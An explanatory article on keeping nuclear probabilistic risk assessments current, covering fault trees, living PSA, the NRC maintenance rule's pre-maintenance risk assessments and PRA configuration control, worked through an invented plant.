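# Keeping Probabilistic Safety Models Current After System Changes

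## What is a probabilistic safety model, and why does it go out of date?

A probabilistic safety model is a mathematical description of the ways a complex system could fail badly, with an estimate of how often each should happen. Nuclear engineers call it a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) or, more often outside the United States, a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Plant owners and regulators use a PRA to decide whether a design change is acceptable, or how long a pump may stay out of service for repair. Its answers depend on how well it matches the plant. The model goes out of date as owners replace equipment and rewrite procedures, as parts wear, and as engineers learn things about accidents that the first analysts did not know. AI developers, who have begun to write their own safety arguments, face a similar problem each time they retrain an AI model or give it new tools.

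*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the general framework to a 1967 proposal by Farmer. It names the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, as the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant. According to the *Review on the Application of Living PSA in Nuclear Power* (2024), a team under N. C. Rasmussen of MIT did the study on two American plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, and the study drew little attention until the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl showed its value.

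### How a PRA arrives at a number

Analysts use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to work out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024) describes three levels of study, based on how far the analysis follows the consequences. Level 1 stops at damage to the reactor core or fuel, Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 covers the effects on public health and the contamination of land. The main result of Level 1 is the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core damage accidents per year of operation.

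Building the model starts with initiating events. *Safety Evaluation by Living Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Johanson and Holmberg, 1994), a Nordic study for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, defines an initiating event as a disturbance in normal operation that the plant can withstand only if its protection and safety systems act. Examples include a pipe break that drains coolant and the loss of power from the grid.

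For each initiating event, or group of similar ones, the analysts draw an event tree. It starts with the initiating event and forks at every safety function the plant needs in response, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either a stable plant or core damage. To find the probability at a fork, analysts usually build a fault tree for the relevant system. They put the system's failure at the top and work down through AND and OR gates to basic events, such as a component failing in a particular way or an operator making a particular error. They stop at basic events because they can still get reliable data at that level.

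An invented plant shows the arithmetic. It loses grid power 0.1 times a year. The reactor then needs cooling water, which any one of three sources can supply in full: pump train A, pump train B (a train is a pump with its own valves, power and controls) or a backup pump. Each train is unavailable with probability 0.01 and the backup with probability 0.1. Core damage follows only if all three fail. If the failures are independent of each other, then

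CDF = 0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per year.

A real PRA does the same for many initiating events and thousands of sequences, and adds up the results.

The fault tree shows where the 0.01 comes from. Suppose a train fails if its pump does not start (probability 0.006) or if its outlet valve stays shut (0.004). Either is enough, so an OR gate joins them, and the two add up to 0.01 near enough. An AND gate then joins train A, train B and the backup. Any combination of basic events that makes the top event true is a cut set. It is a minimal cut set if taking away any one of its events would leave the plant with water. The invented plant has four:

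| Minimal cut set | Probability | Share of CDF, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A, pump B, backup | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pump A, valve B, backup | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Valve A, pump B, backup | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Valve A, valve B, backup | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The shares sum to 10⁻⁶ per year, as before. A larger combination, such as pump A, valve A, pump B and the backup, also leaves the reactor dry, but it contains the cut set in the first row and adds no new information. A tutorial by EPRI (2026), the American electricity industry's research institute, therefore has analysts ignore such non-minimal cut sets and describes the remaining list as an approximate solution to the fault tree. It is approximate because two cut sets can occur together, and a plain sum counts the overlap twice. Here the difference is negligible, since the sum is 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ and the exact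 value is 0.995 × 10⁻⁵.

Independence is a much bigger assumption. Two identical pumps may share a bad batch of grease, or a technician may make the same mistake on both. Engineers call this a common cause failure and usually add it to the model as its own basic event. If a shared cause disables both trains with probability 0.001, it adds 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per year, and the plant's CDF goes from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The shared cause is a tenth as likely as the failure of a single train, but it adds ten times as much to the CDF as the four cut sets in the table combined.

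A frequency of 0.1 per year means that the grid fails once every ten years on average, though the intervals between failures are random. For something as rare as core damage, Siu and colleagues call the average time between events a theoretical concept, useful mainly for computing the probability of an accident within a given period. The estimated frequency is also very uncertain. In their worked example, the analysts are 90 per cent sure that the CDF lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The median is 10⁻⁵, but the high values pull the mean up to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Because of this uncertainty, Johanson and Holmberg advise caution with absolute numbers and think PRA results are more trustworthy for comparing options. Analysts usually need such a comparison when a plant changes, to see how much the risk has changed. But if the starting model describes a plant with a different backup pump,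 the calculated difference may be wrong as well.

Siu and colleagues argue that counting real accidents can't replace a PRA, because it treats all the plants in the sample as exchangeable, meaning identical in design and run under the same conditions. They reject this assumption because risk depends heavily on the details of the individual plant, and because plants have made major safety improvements over the years. I find it hard to see how an owner could accept this argument for having a PRA and then leave the PRA alone for a decade, since the plant's own details change over that time.

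### The safety case around the model

Even with a CDF of 10⁻⁶, the operator still has to argue that the plant is safe enough to run. A safety case sets out that argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It has an objective, claims that together imply the objective is met, arguments that connect the claims to the evidence, and a scope within which all of this holds. The developer or operator bears the burden of proof, and reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

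For the invented plant, the top claim might be that it is safe enough to operate on its present site with its present crew. One supporting claim is that its CDF is below 10⁻⁵ per year, a limit chosen here for illustration. The argument is that the PRA covers the sequences that matter, that its data fit the plant, and that the total CDF comes to 10⁻⁶ per year. The evidence is the PRA itself, pump test records and an independent review. A second supporting claim, that the containment building would hold in a specified accident, might rest on an engineering calculation that uses no probabilities.

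The PRA is thus one piece of evidence, and a safety case can be made without one. The IAEA guide of 2024 cites a requirement that a plant's safety analysis use both deterministic methods, which test the design against a fixed set of challenges, and probabilistic ones. The NRC likewise does not decide questions on PRA results alone. The usual model also leaves out some dangers. The IAEA guide, for example, excludes malicious acts, so a claim about sabotage needs other evidence. Nor can a PRA show that it is complete. The statement that it "covers the sequences that matter" is a judgement, and it belongs in the safety case, where reviewers can challenge it.

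Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s shook confidence in compliance with fixed design rules. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think safety cases work, though there is little empirical evidence for this. Critics say a safety case can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and about as hard to review.

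### What makes them go stale

Engineers describe a good PRA as matching the plant "as-built, as-operated", which means the plant as it physically exists and as people run it, even where the drawings differ. *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (IAEA, 1999) lists several ways this match can fail. The plant can change physically, operationally or organisationally. What people know can also change, through new operating experience, better data, better models, or real events that the PRA turns out to represent badly. The table applies some of these changes to the invented plant, one at a time, starting from 10⁻⁶ per year with independent failures.

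| What changed | In the invented plant | CDF per year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical modification | A new backup pump takes its cooling from train A | 10⁻⁵ |
| Procedure | New instructions slow the operators, and the backup's unavailability rises to 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ageing | Wear raises trains A and B to 0.02 each | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Failure data | A longer record puts grid loss at 0.05 a year | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
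| Knowledge | A new calculation shows that the core needs A and B together, or else the backup | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Error in the model | An analyst entered 0.01 for train B where the records show 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Only the first three rows describe something that happened at the plant. The worst row by far is one of the others, and it concerns a success criterion, the minimum equipment that will do the job. The IAEA report of 1999 warns that success criteria may rest on many significant assumptions that strongly affect the results. In the invented plant, the analysts assumed that one train was enough. Once that proves false, the failure of either train leaves the backup as the last source of water, and the CDF rises by a factor of 200.

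The physical modification also changes the model's logic. The new backup pump may be as reliable as the old one, so an analyst who checks only failure rates will see nothing to update. But the backup now fails whenever train A fails, so the failure of both trains is enough by itself to damage the core. To capture this dependency, the analyst has to redraw the fault tree.

Ageing is gradual, and the data normally used in risk calculations don't show it. The *Review on the Application of Living PSA in Nuclear Power* points out that these calculations generally use average failure data for a type of equipment, which cannot reflect the condition of one worn pump. The change in the data row, by contrast, lowers the core damage frequency (CDF). A stale model can overstate risk as easily as understate it, and when it overstates risk, the owner may spend money on the wrong pump.

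Some faults are present from the start but become visible only when people use the model for a new purpose. The 1999 report describes a plant with three steam generators, the heat exchangers that separate reactor water from turbine steam. Analysts commonly model a tube rupture in only one of the three and assign it the whole frequency. The total is right, but that generator appears three times as likely to have a rupture as it should, and the other two appear to have no chance of one, which distorts any ranking of equipment by importance. The same report says that some early PRAs left out common cause failures. In the invented plant, that would leave out about nine-tenths of the risk.

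All of these problems in the evidence carry over to the safety case. If the analysts discover the shared cause described earlier, the CDF becomes 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the claim that it lies below 10⁻⁵ is false. A safety case can also go out of date while the PRA remains accurate, for example if the regulator tightens the limit or the owner begins to use the plant in a way that the stated scope does not cover. Buhl and colleagues include an expiry condition in their sketch of a safety case for an AI system. The condition allows a margin for expected gains in capability from better prompting and further training, and the developer must prepare a new safety case once the system has used up that margin.

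### Lasting changes and passing configurations

A plant can differ temporarily from its model without making the model out of date. Equipment is routinely out for testing or repair, and the plant's configuration (which equipment is in service, out of service or realigned at a given moment) may change several times in a week. Johanson and Holmberg separate these temporary situations from permanent changes to designs or procedures. They measure permanent changes by nominal risk, which is based on long-run average unavailabilities, and temporary ones by instantaneous risk, which is based on what the staff currently know about the plant.

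If a crew takes train A apart on Tuesday morning, its unavailability is 1 until they put it back in service, and the instantaneous CDF of the invented plant is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ per year, a hundred times the nominal value. By Tuesday evening it may have returned to normal. The model doesn't need to be revised for this, provided that the long-run average already includes such outages. But someone does need to run it with train A switched off, preferably the day before the work. In the United States, the NRC's maintenance rule requires plants to assess the risk before such work.

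The software that does this is called a risk monitor. According to the 2024 review, the first was the Essential Systems Status Monitor, which entered use in 1988 at the British plants Heysham and Torness. Johanson and Holmberg describe how operators at Heysham 2 compared the current failure frequency of the post-trip cooling systems with its nominal baseline. If the frequency was up to ten times the baseline, they could continue without a time limit. Between ten and a hundred times, the limit was 36 hours, and above a hundred times, they had to take remedial action immediately. On Tuesday morning, the invented plant would be exactly at the hundredfold threshold.

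The same authors distinguish evident events, such as a pump being taken apart in the workshop, from hidden ones, such as a standby pump developing a fault that would make it fail if called upon. The faulty standby pump looks the same as a healthy one until somebody tests it, so even a risk monitor's up-to-the-minute calculation has to treat part of the plant's condition as a matter of probability.

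The monitor also takes its logic and data from the underlying PRA. In a footnote, the IAEA report of 1999 distinguishes reconfiguring a monitor, which staff may do every day, from updating it, which means revising its models and data in step with the PRA. The staff of the invented plant could reconfigure their monitor diligently, recording every pump outage to the minute, and still get the wrong answer each time if its model had not been updated to include the new backup's dependence on train A.

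### The living PSA

A model that its owners keep current is called a "living PSA". The concept was in use by May 1990, when a workshop on living PSA, the second in its series, took place in Hamburg. Johanson and Holmberg's January 1994 report cites papers from that workshop. The 2024 review therefore dates the proposal of the concept too late, at around 1995.

That report came out of a Nordic research project that ran from 1990 to 1993 and tried the idea on PRAs of working reactors, mainly Oskarshamn 2 in Sweden. The utilities already had what the report calls a basic PSA, a static model of the plant's average risk. Johanson and Holmberg wanted to bring it into daily work, and they describe living PSA as "a daily safety management system". Plant staff would use it to compare proposed design changes, plan tests and repairs, and calculate how close past incidents had come to core damage. Johanson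 and Holmberg estimated that a first plant-specific PRA would take roughly five to ten person-years, and that updating it would take half to one person-year annually. They expected monitoring and follow-up of the risk to need a larger permanent staff.

In the 1994 report, "living" covers both the revision of the model and its daily use to track configurations. The IAEA's 1999 report (IAEA-TECDOC-1106) separates the two. It assigns daily tracking to the risk monitor and defines a living PSA as a PSA of the plant that is "updated as necessary to reflect the current design and operational features". The definition also requires documentation that lets a reader relate each aspect of the model directly to plant information or, where none exists, to an assumption the analysts made.

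In practice, the second half makes the first possible. Suppose the invented plant's engineers issue a new drawing of the backup pump's cooling pipes. If the PRA's files record that the backup's independence from train A is based on the old drawing, the analyst knows at once what to re-examine. Without that record, the analyst must search the whole model or rely on the memory of someone who may have retired. The IAEA report therefore recommends a database that links every source document to the parts of the PRA that use it. It also advises teams to build the documentation from the start of the project, since reconstructing it afterwards takes much more effort. Plants' procedures for logging and screening changes developed around this requirement.

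The agency's current 2024 guide uses a looser definition, which counts any PSA that is regularly updated as living. It adds that a specified process should start each update and that the owner should regularly review the model to make sure it still represents the plant. The 2024 review states that most nuclear plants in the world now maintain their PRAs as living PSAs. That may well be true under the looser definition, but a model updated on schedule every few years can still include, between updates, a pump that the plant has already replaced.

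## What must a nuclear plant assess before maintenance?

Before maintenance starts, the owner of an American nuclear plant must assess how much the work will increase risk. At the invented plant, for example, core damage frequency rose a hundredfold when the crew took train A apart on Tuesday morning. The assessment is required by section 50.65 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.65), which engineers call the maintenance rule. When the NRC first issued the rule in 1991, it only recommended the assessment. It made the assessment mandatory in 1999, after inspectors found that some plants sometimes skipped it.

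### How a recommendation became a duty

Lochbaum (2016), in *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule*, traces the rule to the mid-1980s, when poor maintenance was causing a growing number of safety problems. Sometimes routine work, such as replacing a gasket, broke equipment that had been running well. The NRC published the rule on 10 July 1991, and it took effect on 10 July 1996. It mainly required owners to set performance goals for their equipment, monitor the results and correct any shortfall. A sentence in paragraph (a)(3) added that, during maintenance, owners "should" take into account all the equipment out of service and the overall effect on safety functions.

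In *Potential Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3) of the Maintenance Rule*, the NRC's executive director, Callan (1997), told the commissioners that the agency could not enforce pre-maintenance assessments because the rule said plants "should" do them. The Commission had chosen the word on purpose but had not clearly explained why. Yet it had apparently expected an assessment in every case, ranging from a simple engineering judgement to a calculation with an on-line living PRA.

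Meanwhile, plants were doing more maintenance with the reactor running. According to an industry figure cited by Callan, the median refuelling outage fell from about 78 days in 1990 to 52 days in 1995, partly because owners had moved work out of the outage. The older controls did not fit this practice. A plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, limit how long equipment may be out of service before the operators must shut the reactor down. Those limits assume one random failure and a reasonable time to repair it. Travers (1999), in *Final Revision to 10 CFR 50.65 to Require Licensees to Perform Assessments*, quotes 1994 letters from senior NRC officials warning the industry that working on several trains at once could harm safety without breaking the technical specifications.

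The NRC started inspecting plants against the rule in 1996 and had issued reports on 21 inspections by 27 May 1997. Sixteen of the 21 sites, about three-quarters, had weaknesses in their pre-maintenance assessments. At five of these, inspectors found at least one case in which staff had made no assessment. The other 11 had weak programmes but no missed assessments in the sample.

Surry, one of the two plants in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, was among the five that missed assessments. At its Unit 1, one spray valve had been unavailable and a leaking relief valve blocked since April 1996, nine months before the inspection. When staff took other equipment out of service, they relied on analyses that assumed both valves worked. The inspectors counted five unanalysed configurations for this reason alone.

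At Perry, the staff had calculated a core damage frequency of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year for a large planned outage of one safety division. Unplanned repairs then put two more systems out of service, and nobody analysed the new combination. Inspectors at Cooper found 20 jobs that staff had added to weekly schedules with no apparent assessment, although none of the resulting configurations looked very risky.

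The inspectors looked at a sample of configurations and did not always calculate the risk of the ones that staff had missed, so these figures are a better measure of how often the process failed than of how much danger resulted. By July 1998 the NRC had inspected every American site. According to *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants*, a May 2000 NRC guide, all owners had set up assessment programmes, but the inspectors had found a number of missed assessments, including some that involved a significant increase in risk.

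At the five sites without weaknesses, PRA specialists took part in planning and scheduling and talked regularly to the operators, and the sites had a way of dealing with unplanned repairs. Millstone 3, for example, froze its work schedule three weeks ahead and had the PRA group review it. Any later change needed a PRA review, management approval or both.

Callan told the commissioners they could leave the rule alone, change "should" to "shall", or rewrite the provision to set standards for the assessment methods and possibly limits on the risk. He recommended "shall" as a minimum, but he recognized that an owner could then use a poor method, enter a configuration that the NRC's staff thought imprudent, and still comply, as long as somebody had assessed safety first.

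### What paragraph (a)(4) says

Besides making assessments mandatory, the NRC's draft of September 1998 would have required owners to use them to ensure that the plant was never in a "risk significant" configuration. Nearly all of the 34 sources that commented were concerned about the wording. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, said the terms were new and subjective. Travers replied that they came from the explanation published with the 1991 rule. But he accepted that readers could take the draft as a ban on risky configurations, however small the risk or short the time, and the staff replaced the prohibition with a requirement to "manage" the risk.

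The final version, published on 19 July 1999 as paragraph (a)(4), requires the licence holder to "assess and manage the increase in risk" that proposed maintenance may cause before the work begins. Maintenance includes routine tests, tests after a repair, and corrective and preventive work. The duty applies whether the reactor is running or shut down.

In practice, most of the detail comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), or NUMARC 93-01. The NRC endorsed an earlier version of section 11, which covers these assessments, in 2000. Under the guideline, a plant assesses risk by working out how much the planned work adds to it, and manages risk by making sure that staff know about it and controlling it where appropriate. If a pump breaks down, the crew may start restoring it before anyone has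 finished the assessment.

Paragraph (a)(4) also lets owners limit the assessment to equipment that matters for public health and safety, if they identify it through a "risk-informed evaluation process". Under the guideline, this means the equipment in the plant's Level 1 PRA for internal events, plus anything else that the plant has rated as highly significant. Owners may then leave out items in the PRA whose significance stays low whatever else is out of service. This condition matters because a valve with almost no effect on risk in an intact plant may become important once train A is out of service. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, wanted the rule itself to require that equipment be judged "for the proposed configuration", but the NRC adopted the rule without those words.

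In 1998, NEI also objected that the duty overlapped with the technical specifications and that the range of equipment was impractical. Travers answered that the technical specifications could normally serve as the assessment when a single item was out of service, but were unsuitable for controlling several outages at once. The option to narrow the scope dealt with much of the objection about the range of equipment.

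Paragraph (a)(4) does not require a plant to have a PRA. The guideline accepts quantitative methods, qualitative methods or a mixture. For a reactor that is shut down, the assessment is usually a qualitative check on five functions: removing heat, keeping enough water in the system, supplying power, preventing an unwanted chain reaction and closing the containment. The paragraph also sets no numerical limit on risk and no schedule for updating an existing PRA. Those duties come from other rules and licence conditions. NEI asks that a PRA used for this purpose "reasonably" reflect the plant as built and its operating practices, meaning that any mismatch must be too small to realistically lead to a wrong assessment.

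### Calculating the risk of an outage

For plants that use numbers, section 11 of the guideline multiplies the increase in CDF by the time the plant spends in the configuration. The result is the incremental core damage probability (ICDP):

ICDP = (CDF in the configuration − baseline CDF) × duration in years.

Suppose the crew needs 72 hours for train A, which is 72/8,760, or 0.0082, of a year. With the train out, the CDF is 10⁻⁴ per year, as before, against a baseline of 10⁻⁶. Then

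ICDP = (10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶) × 0.0082 ≈ 8.1 × 10⁻⁷.

The job adds a little under one chance in a million of core damage. The guideline gives the following bands, taken from an earlier EPRI guide, for deciding what to do about it. The middle column is for a large early release of radioactive material, with the added risk calculated in the same way.

| ICDP | Incremental large early release probability | What the plant does |
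|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Uses normal work controls |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers factors that it cannot quantify and takes risk management actions |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally enter the configuration voluntarily |

The 72-hour job falls in the lowest band, though not by much. It would reach 10⁻⁶ after about 88 hours. Other configurations of the invented plant get there much sooner or much later:

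| Out of service | CDF per year | ICDP over 72 hours | Time to reach 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup pump | 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 41 days |
| Train A | 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 88 hours |
| Train A and backup pump | 10⁻³ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 hours |
| Trains A and B | 10⁻² | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 53 minutes |

Taking out the backup pump alone adds little risk, but taking it out together with train A raises the ICDP to ten times the figure for train A alone. An owner who assessed the two jobs separately and added the results would get 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ and expect to need only normal controls. The correct figure is about nine times as high. The staff at Surry made the same kind of mistake when they left the two faulty valves out of their analysis of each new outage.

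A short job can have a small ICDP even if it puts the plant in a very dangerous state. The guideline therefore also recommends careful thought before voluntarily entering a configuration with a CDF above 10⁻³ per year, and keeping any such period very short. In its 2000 guide, the NRC neither endorsed nor rejected that figure. An owner may choose other thresholds, including ones based on the increase over the plant's own baseline. The choice of threshold can change the required response. Under the British scheme at Heysham 2, described above, a hundredfold increase was the boundary for immediate remedial action, whereas under the ICDP bands the invented plant's crew could work on train A for more than three days with normal controls.

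A PRA's average CDF usually includes the chance that equipment is out of service for maintenance. If planners know that all other equipment is in service during a particular configuration, the guideline lets them set the maintenance terms for that equipment to zero. It also lets them use a zero-maintenance CDF as the baseline in the subtraction.

The guideline does not require this calculation when only one train is out for its planned time. Under the guideline, the technical specifications are adequate control in that case, and the assessment may be limited to unusual external conditions such as severe weather or an unstable grid. For the invented plant, checking those conditions could matter more than the calculation. If a storm raised the frequency of grid loss from 0.1 to 1 per year for the duration of the work, the CDF with train A out would be 10⁻³ per year and the ICDP over 72 hours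 would be 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, so it would be sensible to wait for better weather.

If the work can't wait, the plant takes risk management actions. Some raise awareness, such as briefing the operators and the crew or getting a manager's approval. Others shorten the job, such as collecting the parts beforehand, practising on a mock-up or working around the clock. A third kind reduces the danger during the job. At the invented plant, the obvious steps would be to keep other workers away from train B, the backup pump and the electrical switchyard, where a mistake could cut off power from the grid. NEI does not expect owners to calculate how much these actions help, so the ICDP generally stays the same after they are taken.

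Small risks also add up. If the invented plant took train A out for 72 hours every month, each job would stay below 10⁻⁶, but twelve of them would add about 10⁻⁵ in a year, ten times the plant's baseline risk. Under the guideline, plants that routinely enter the higher bands should consider checking the total. An owner who follows that advice literally could miss this case, since none of the twelve jobs reaches those bands. However, if a permanent change to the maintenance programme increases the time equipment spends out of service, the owner should evaluate its effect on average risk, as for any other permanent change to the plant. A temporary alteration made for maintenance, such as a bypass, needs screening under the rule for plant changes (10 CFR 50.59) if it is expected to last more than 90 days with the reactor at power.

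### Risk matrices and risk monitors

Many plants in the 1990s used a risk matrix instead of running their PRA for each job. The matrix was a chart of equipment combinations that analysts had assessed beforehand, often colour-coded by risk. A matrix is quick to read, but it covers only the combinations that analysts thought to include. Surry's matrix contained 12 of the plant's 44 highly significant items. A complete matrix for 44 items would need 946 entries for pairs and another 13,244 for groups of three. Catawba, Sequoyah and Davis-Besse had no guidance for three or more items out of service at once. Staff at Sequoyah and Davis-Besse used experience and judgement for combinations outside the matrix.

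A risk monitor avoids this problem because staff can enter any combination of the equipment in its model. Several of the plants in Callan's survey used a program called EOOS ("equipment out of service"). Waterford's version showed coloured risk levels, and the riskier configurations needed a senior manager's approval. Millstone 3 deliberately overstated the risk by entering all of a day's planned work as if it happened at the same time.

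Having the software did not guarantee a good assessment. Grand Gulf had EOOS, but in one case its staff took an emergency diesel generator out of service without running the program. Users at Prairie Island did not know some of their program's limitations, though inspectors found no configuration in which this had made a significant difference. Hope Creek's operators knew their matrices so well that the inspectors thought it made up for some of the gaps. Callan's evidence covers only 21 sites, but involving people who understood the PRA seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of tool.

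### When the calculation sets the deadline

The assessments described so far apply in addition to the fixed time limits in the technical specifications. If those allow 72 hours for train A, a low ICDP does not permit the crew to exceed that limit. Some owners have obtained licence amendments that let them extend the limit using a risk-informed completion time, which they calculate from the PRA for the plant's actual configuration.

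At the invented plant, the ICDP with train A out reaches 10⁻⁶ after 88 hours, and the plant would then have to take risk management actions. If the licence set the completion time limit at an ICDP of 10⁻⁵, train A could stay out for about 37 days. The plant could then wait for a pump part from abroad instead of shutting down on the fourth day.

The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), the inspection procedure in effect since 1 September 2026, sets out what inspectors should check when a plant uses such a time. The PRA should be in its zero-maintenance state, because including average maintenance raises the baseline and makes the calculated increase smaller. Equipment that the calculation counts as working must be available. The owner must also add up the risk accumulated over 52 weeks from all periods beyond the original time limits, which addresses the problem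 of the twelve monthly outages.

A breakdown needs different treatment from planned work because whatever broke train A may have affected train B too. With the shared cause from the earlier example, which disables both trains with probability 0.001, the failure of train A raises the probability that train B has failed from about 0.01, the value during planned work on a healthy train A, to about 0.1. The CDF is then 10⁻³ per year, ten times as high as during planned work on the same train. When staff cannot rule out a common cause with high confidence, the procedure requires them either to include it in the calculation or to take extra risk management actions.

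An out-of-date PRA does more harm when a plant uses risk-informed completion times. In the example of the replacement backup pump that draws its cooling from train A, a PRA that still describes the old pump would give the crew 88 hours before the ICDP reached 10⁻⁶. In the real plant, taking out train A also disables the backup, so the CDF is 10⁻³ per year and the ICDP reaches 10⁻⁶ in just under nine hours. The crew would follow every step correctly and still pass the threshold during the first day without knowing it. Owners who use these completion times therefore take on explicit duties to update their PRA.

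### When an assessment is missing or wrong

Inspectors check at least 10 cases a year at a site with one reactor. The minimum is 12 for most sites with two. They look at whether the staff made the assessment in time, included complete information, and used their tool within its limits. They also walk through the plant to find risks that the work has introduced, such as a blocked sprinkler or an opening in a flood barrier, and check that the promised risk management actions are in place and stay there as long as the plant needs them. For selected cases, the NRC recommends that they also examine how the owner keeps the PRA matched to the plant.

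If an assessment is missing or inadequate, the NRC has to decide how much it mattered. The owner may have to calculate the risk afterwards, even if the equipment is already back in service, or the NRC may do its own calculation. Travers said in 1999 that the severity of a violation would depend on the risk of the configuration that the plant had failed to assess properly. A missed assessment that led to no significant risk would normally be a low-level violation without a formal citation. He expected the NRC's new oversight system to also grade violations by their safety significance.

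Suppose the invented plant's crew works on train A for 72 hours without assessing the risk. An inspector later calculates an ICDP of 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the band for normal work controls. If the backup pump is also out during the work, the ICDP is 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the plant should have taken risk management actions. The second omission is the more serious violation, although the crew skipped the same step both times. Callan had raised a drawback of this grading method two years earlier. Staff who do not know their plant's risk may have avoided harm mostly by luck, and they may enter a worse configuration next time.

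Under the guideline, owners who follow a documented process do not have to record the basis of each assessment. This saves a lot of paperwork for routine jobs, but the inspector needs to reconstruct what happened, and without a record it is harder to find out later why somebody thought a combination was safe.

### Views of the rule and the text in force

The industry was keener on mandatory assessments than NEI's objections suggest. Before 1999, owners with good assessment programmes could not use them to justify other risk-informed changes, such as longer repair times, because the programmes were voluntary. Callan therefore expected the industry to support a requirement, and he noted that every plant inspected by then was already treating the recommendation as mandatory. When the draft came out, NEI called it "a significant new requirement". That objection is consistent with industry support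 if owners wanted credit for their assessments but did not want an undefined ban on risky configurations.

Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC, called the maintenance rule the best thing the agency had done in his nearly 40-year career. He was praising the monitoring of equipment and did not discuss the assessment before maintenance. Callan's objection to a plain "shall" is more relevant to paragraph (a)(4). Adding the word "manage" partly resolves his objection, since an owner can no longer calculate a high risk and ignore it. But the rule still sets no standard for the method, so catching a bad method depends on the guideline and the inspectors.

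The duty remains in force, and inspectors must check compliance with it under the NRC's procedure of September 2026. The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), a draft guide, reproduces the rule with its 1999 wording unchanged. Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules for commercial nuclear plants, has a parallel provision in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance, repair, and inspection programs* (10 CFR 53.715). Under paragraph (d), the licence holder "must assess and manage" the increase in risk before the same kinds of maintenance. The paragraph omits the sentence that lets owners limit the assessment to significant equipment. It doesn't require a PRA or set an update schedule either.

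In July 2026 the NRC proposed a large revision of its reactor rules, including Parts 50 and 53. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes the 17 main provisions, none of which concerns the duty to assess maintenance risk. The proposal is about 550 pages long, however, and could still contain a smaller amendment to either section. The comment period ended on 31 August, and the final rule is planned for 29 December 2026, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

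One of the 17 provisions would let owners use quantitative risk results to show that a permanent change to the plant causes no "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood of accidents or equipment malfunctions, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. This test helps determine whether owners need the NRC's approval before making the change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the provision as an optional addition to the existing analysis. If an owner relied on the PRA in this way, an error in it could matter for the rest of the plant's life, whereas an error in a maintenance assessment usually matters for a few days.

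## How is a plant's risk model kept matched to the plant?

PRA configuration control is the programme that keeps a plant's risk model in line with the plant. Staff track plant changes and new data, work out which affect the PRA, and periodically release a revised version. Engineers call the approved version the model of record, and staff base decisions on it until the next release. No single American rule requires every owner to run such a programme. For most reactors, the duty comes with optional arrangements the owner has adopted, and its wording varies between them.

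### Where the duty comes from

American plant owners must keep current their final safety analysis report, the description of the plant and its safety analyses that they filed to get the licence. *Maintenance of records, making of reports* (10 CFR 50.71, eCFR) requires a revision either every year or six months after each refuelling outage, with at most 24 months between revisions. Owners of older plants have no such general duty to update the PRA, even under the maintenance rule.

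The duty arises when an owner asks for more freedom on the strength of the PRA's results. The NRC calls these arrangements risk-informed programmes. The NRC's inspection procedure of September 2026 describes four of them:

| Programme | What the owner gains | What it requires of the PRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.69 | Lighter rules for safety-related equipment that matters little to risk | A review at least every two refuelling outages, with updates "as appropriate" |
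| Risk-informed completion times, under the guideline NEI 06-09-A | Repair deadlines calculated for the actual configuration | An update at least every two refuelling cycles |
| NFPA 805, a fire protection standard | Freedom to make some fire protection changes without prior NRC approval | A match with the plant as built, operated and maintained, and with its operating experience |
| Surveillance frequency control | Control over how often to test equipment | Technical adequacy under Regulatory Guide 1.200 and the industry's PRA standard |

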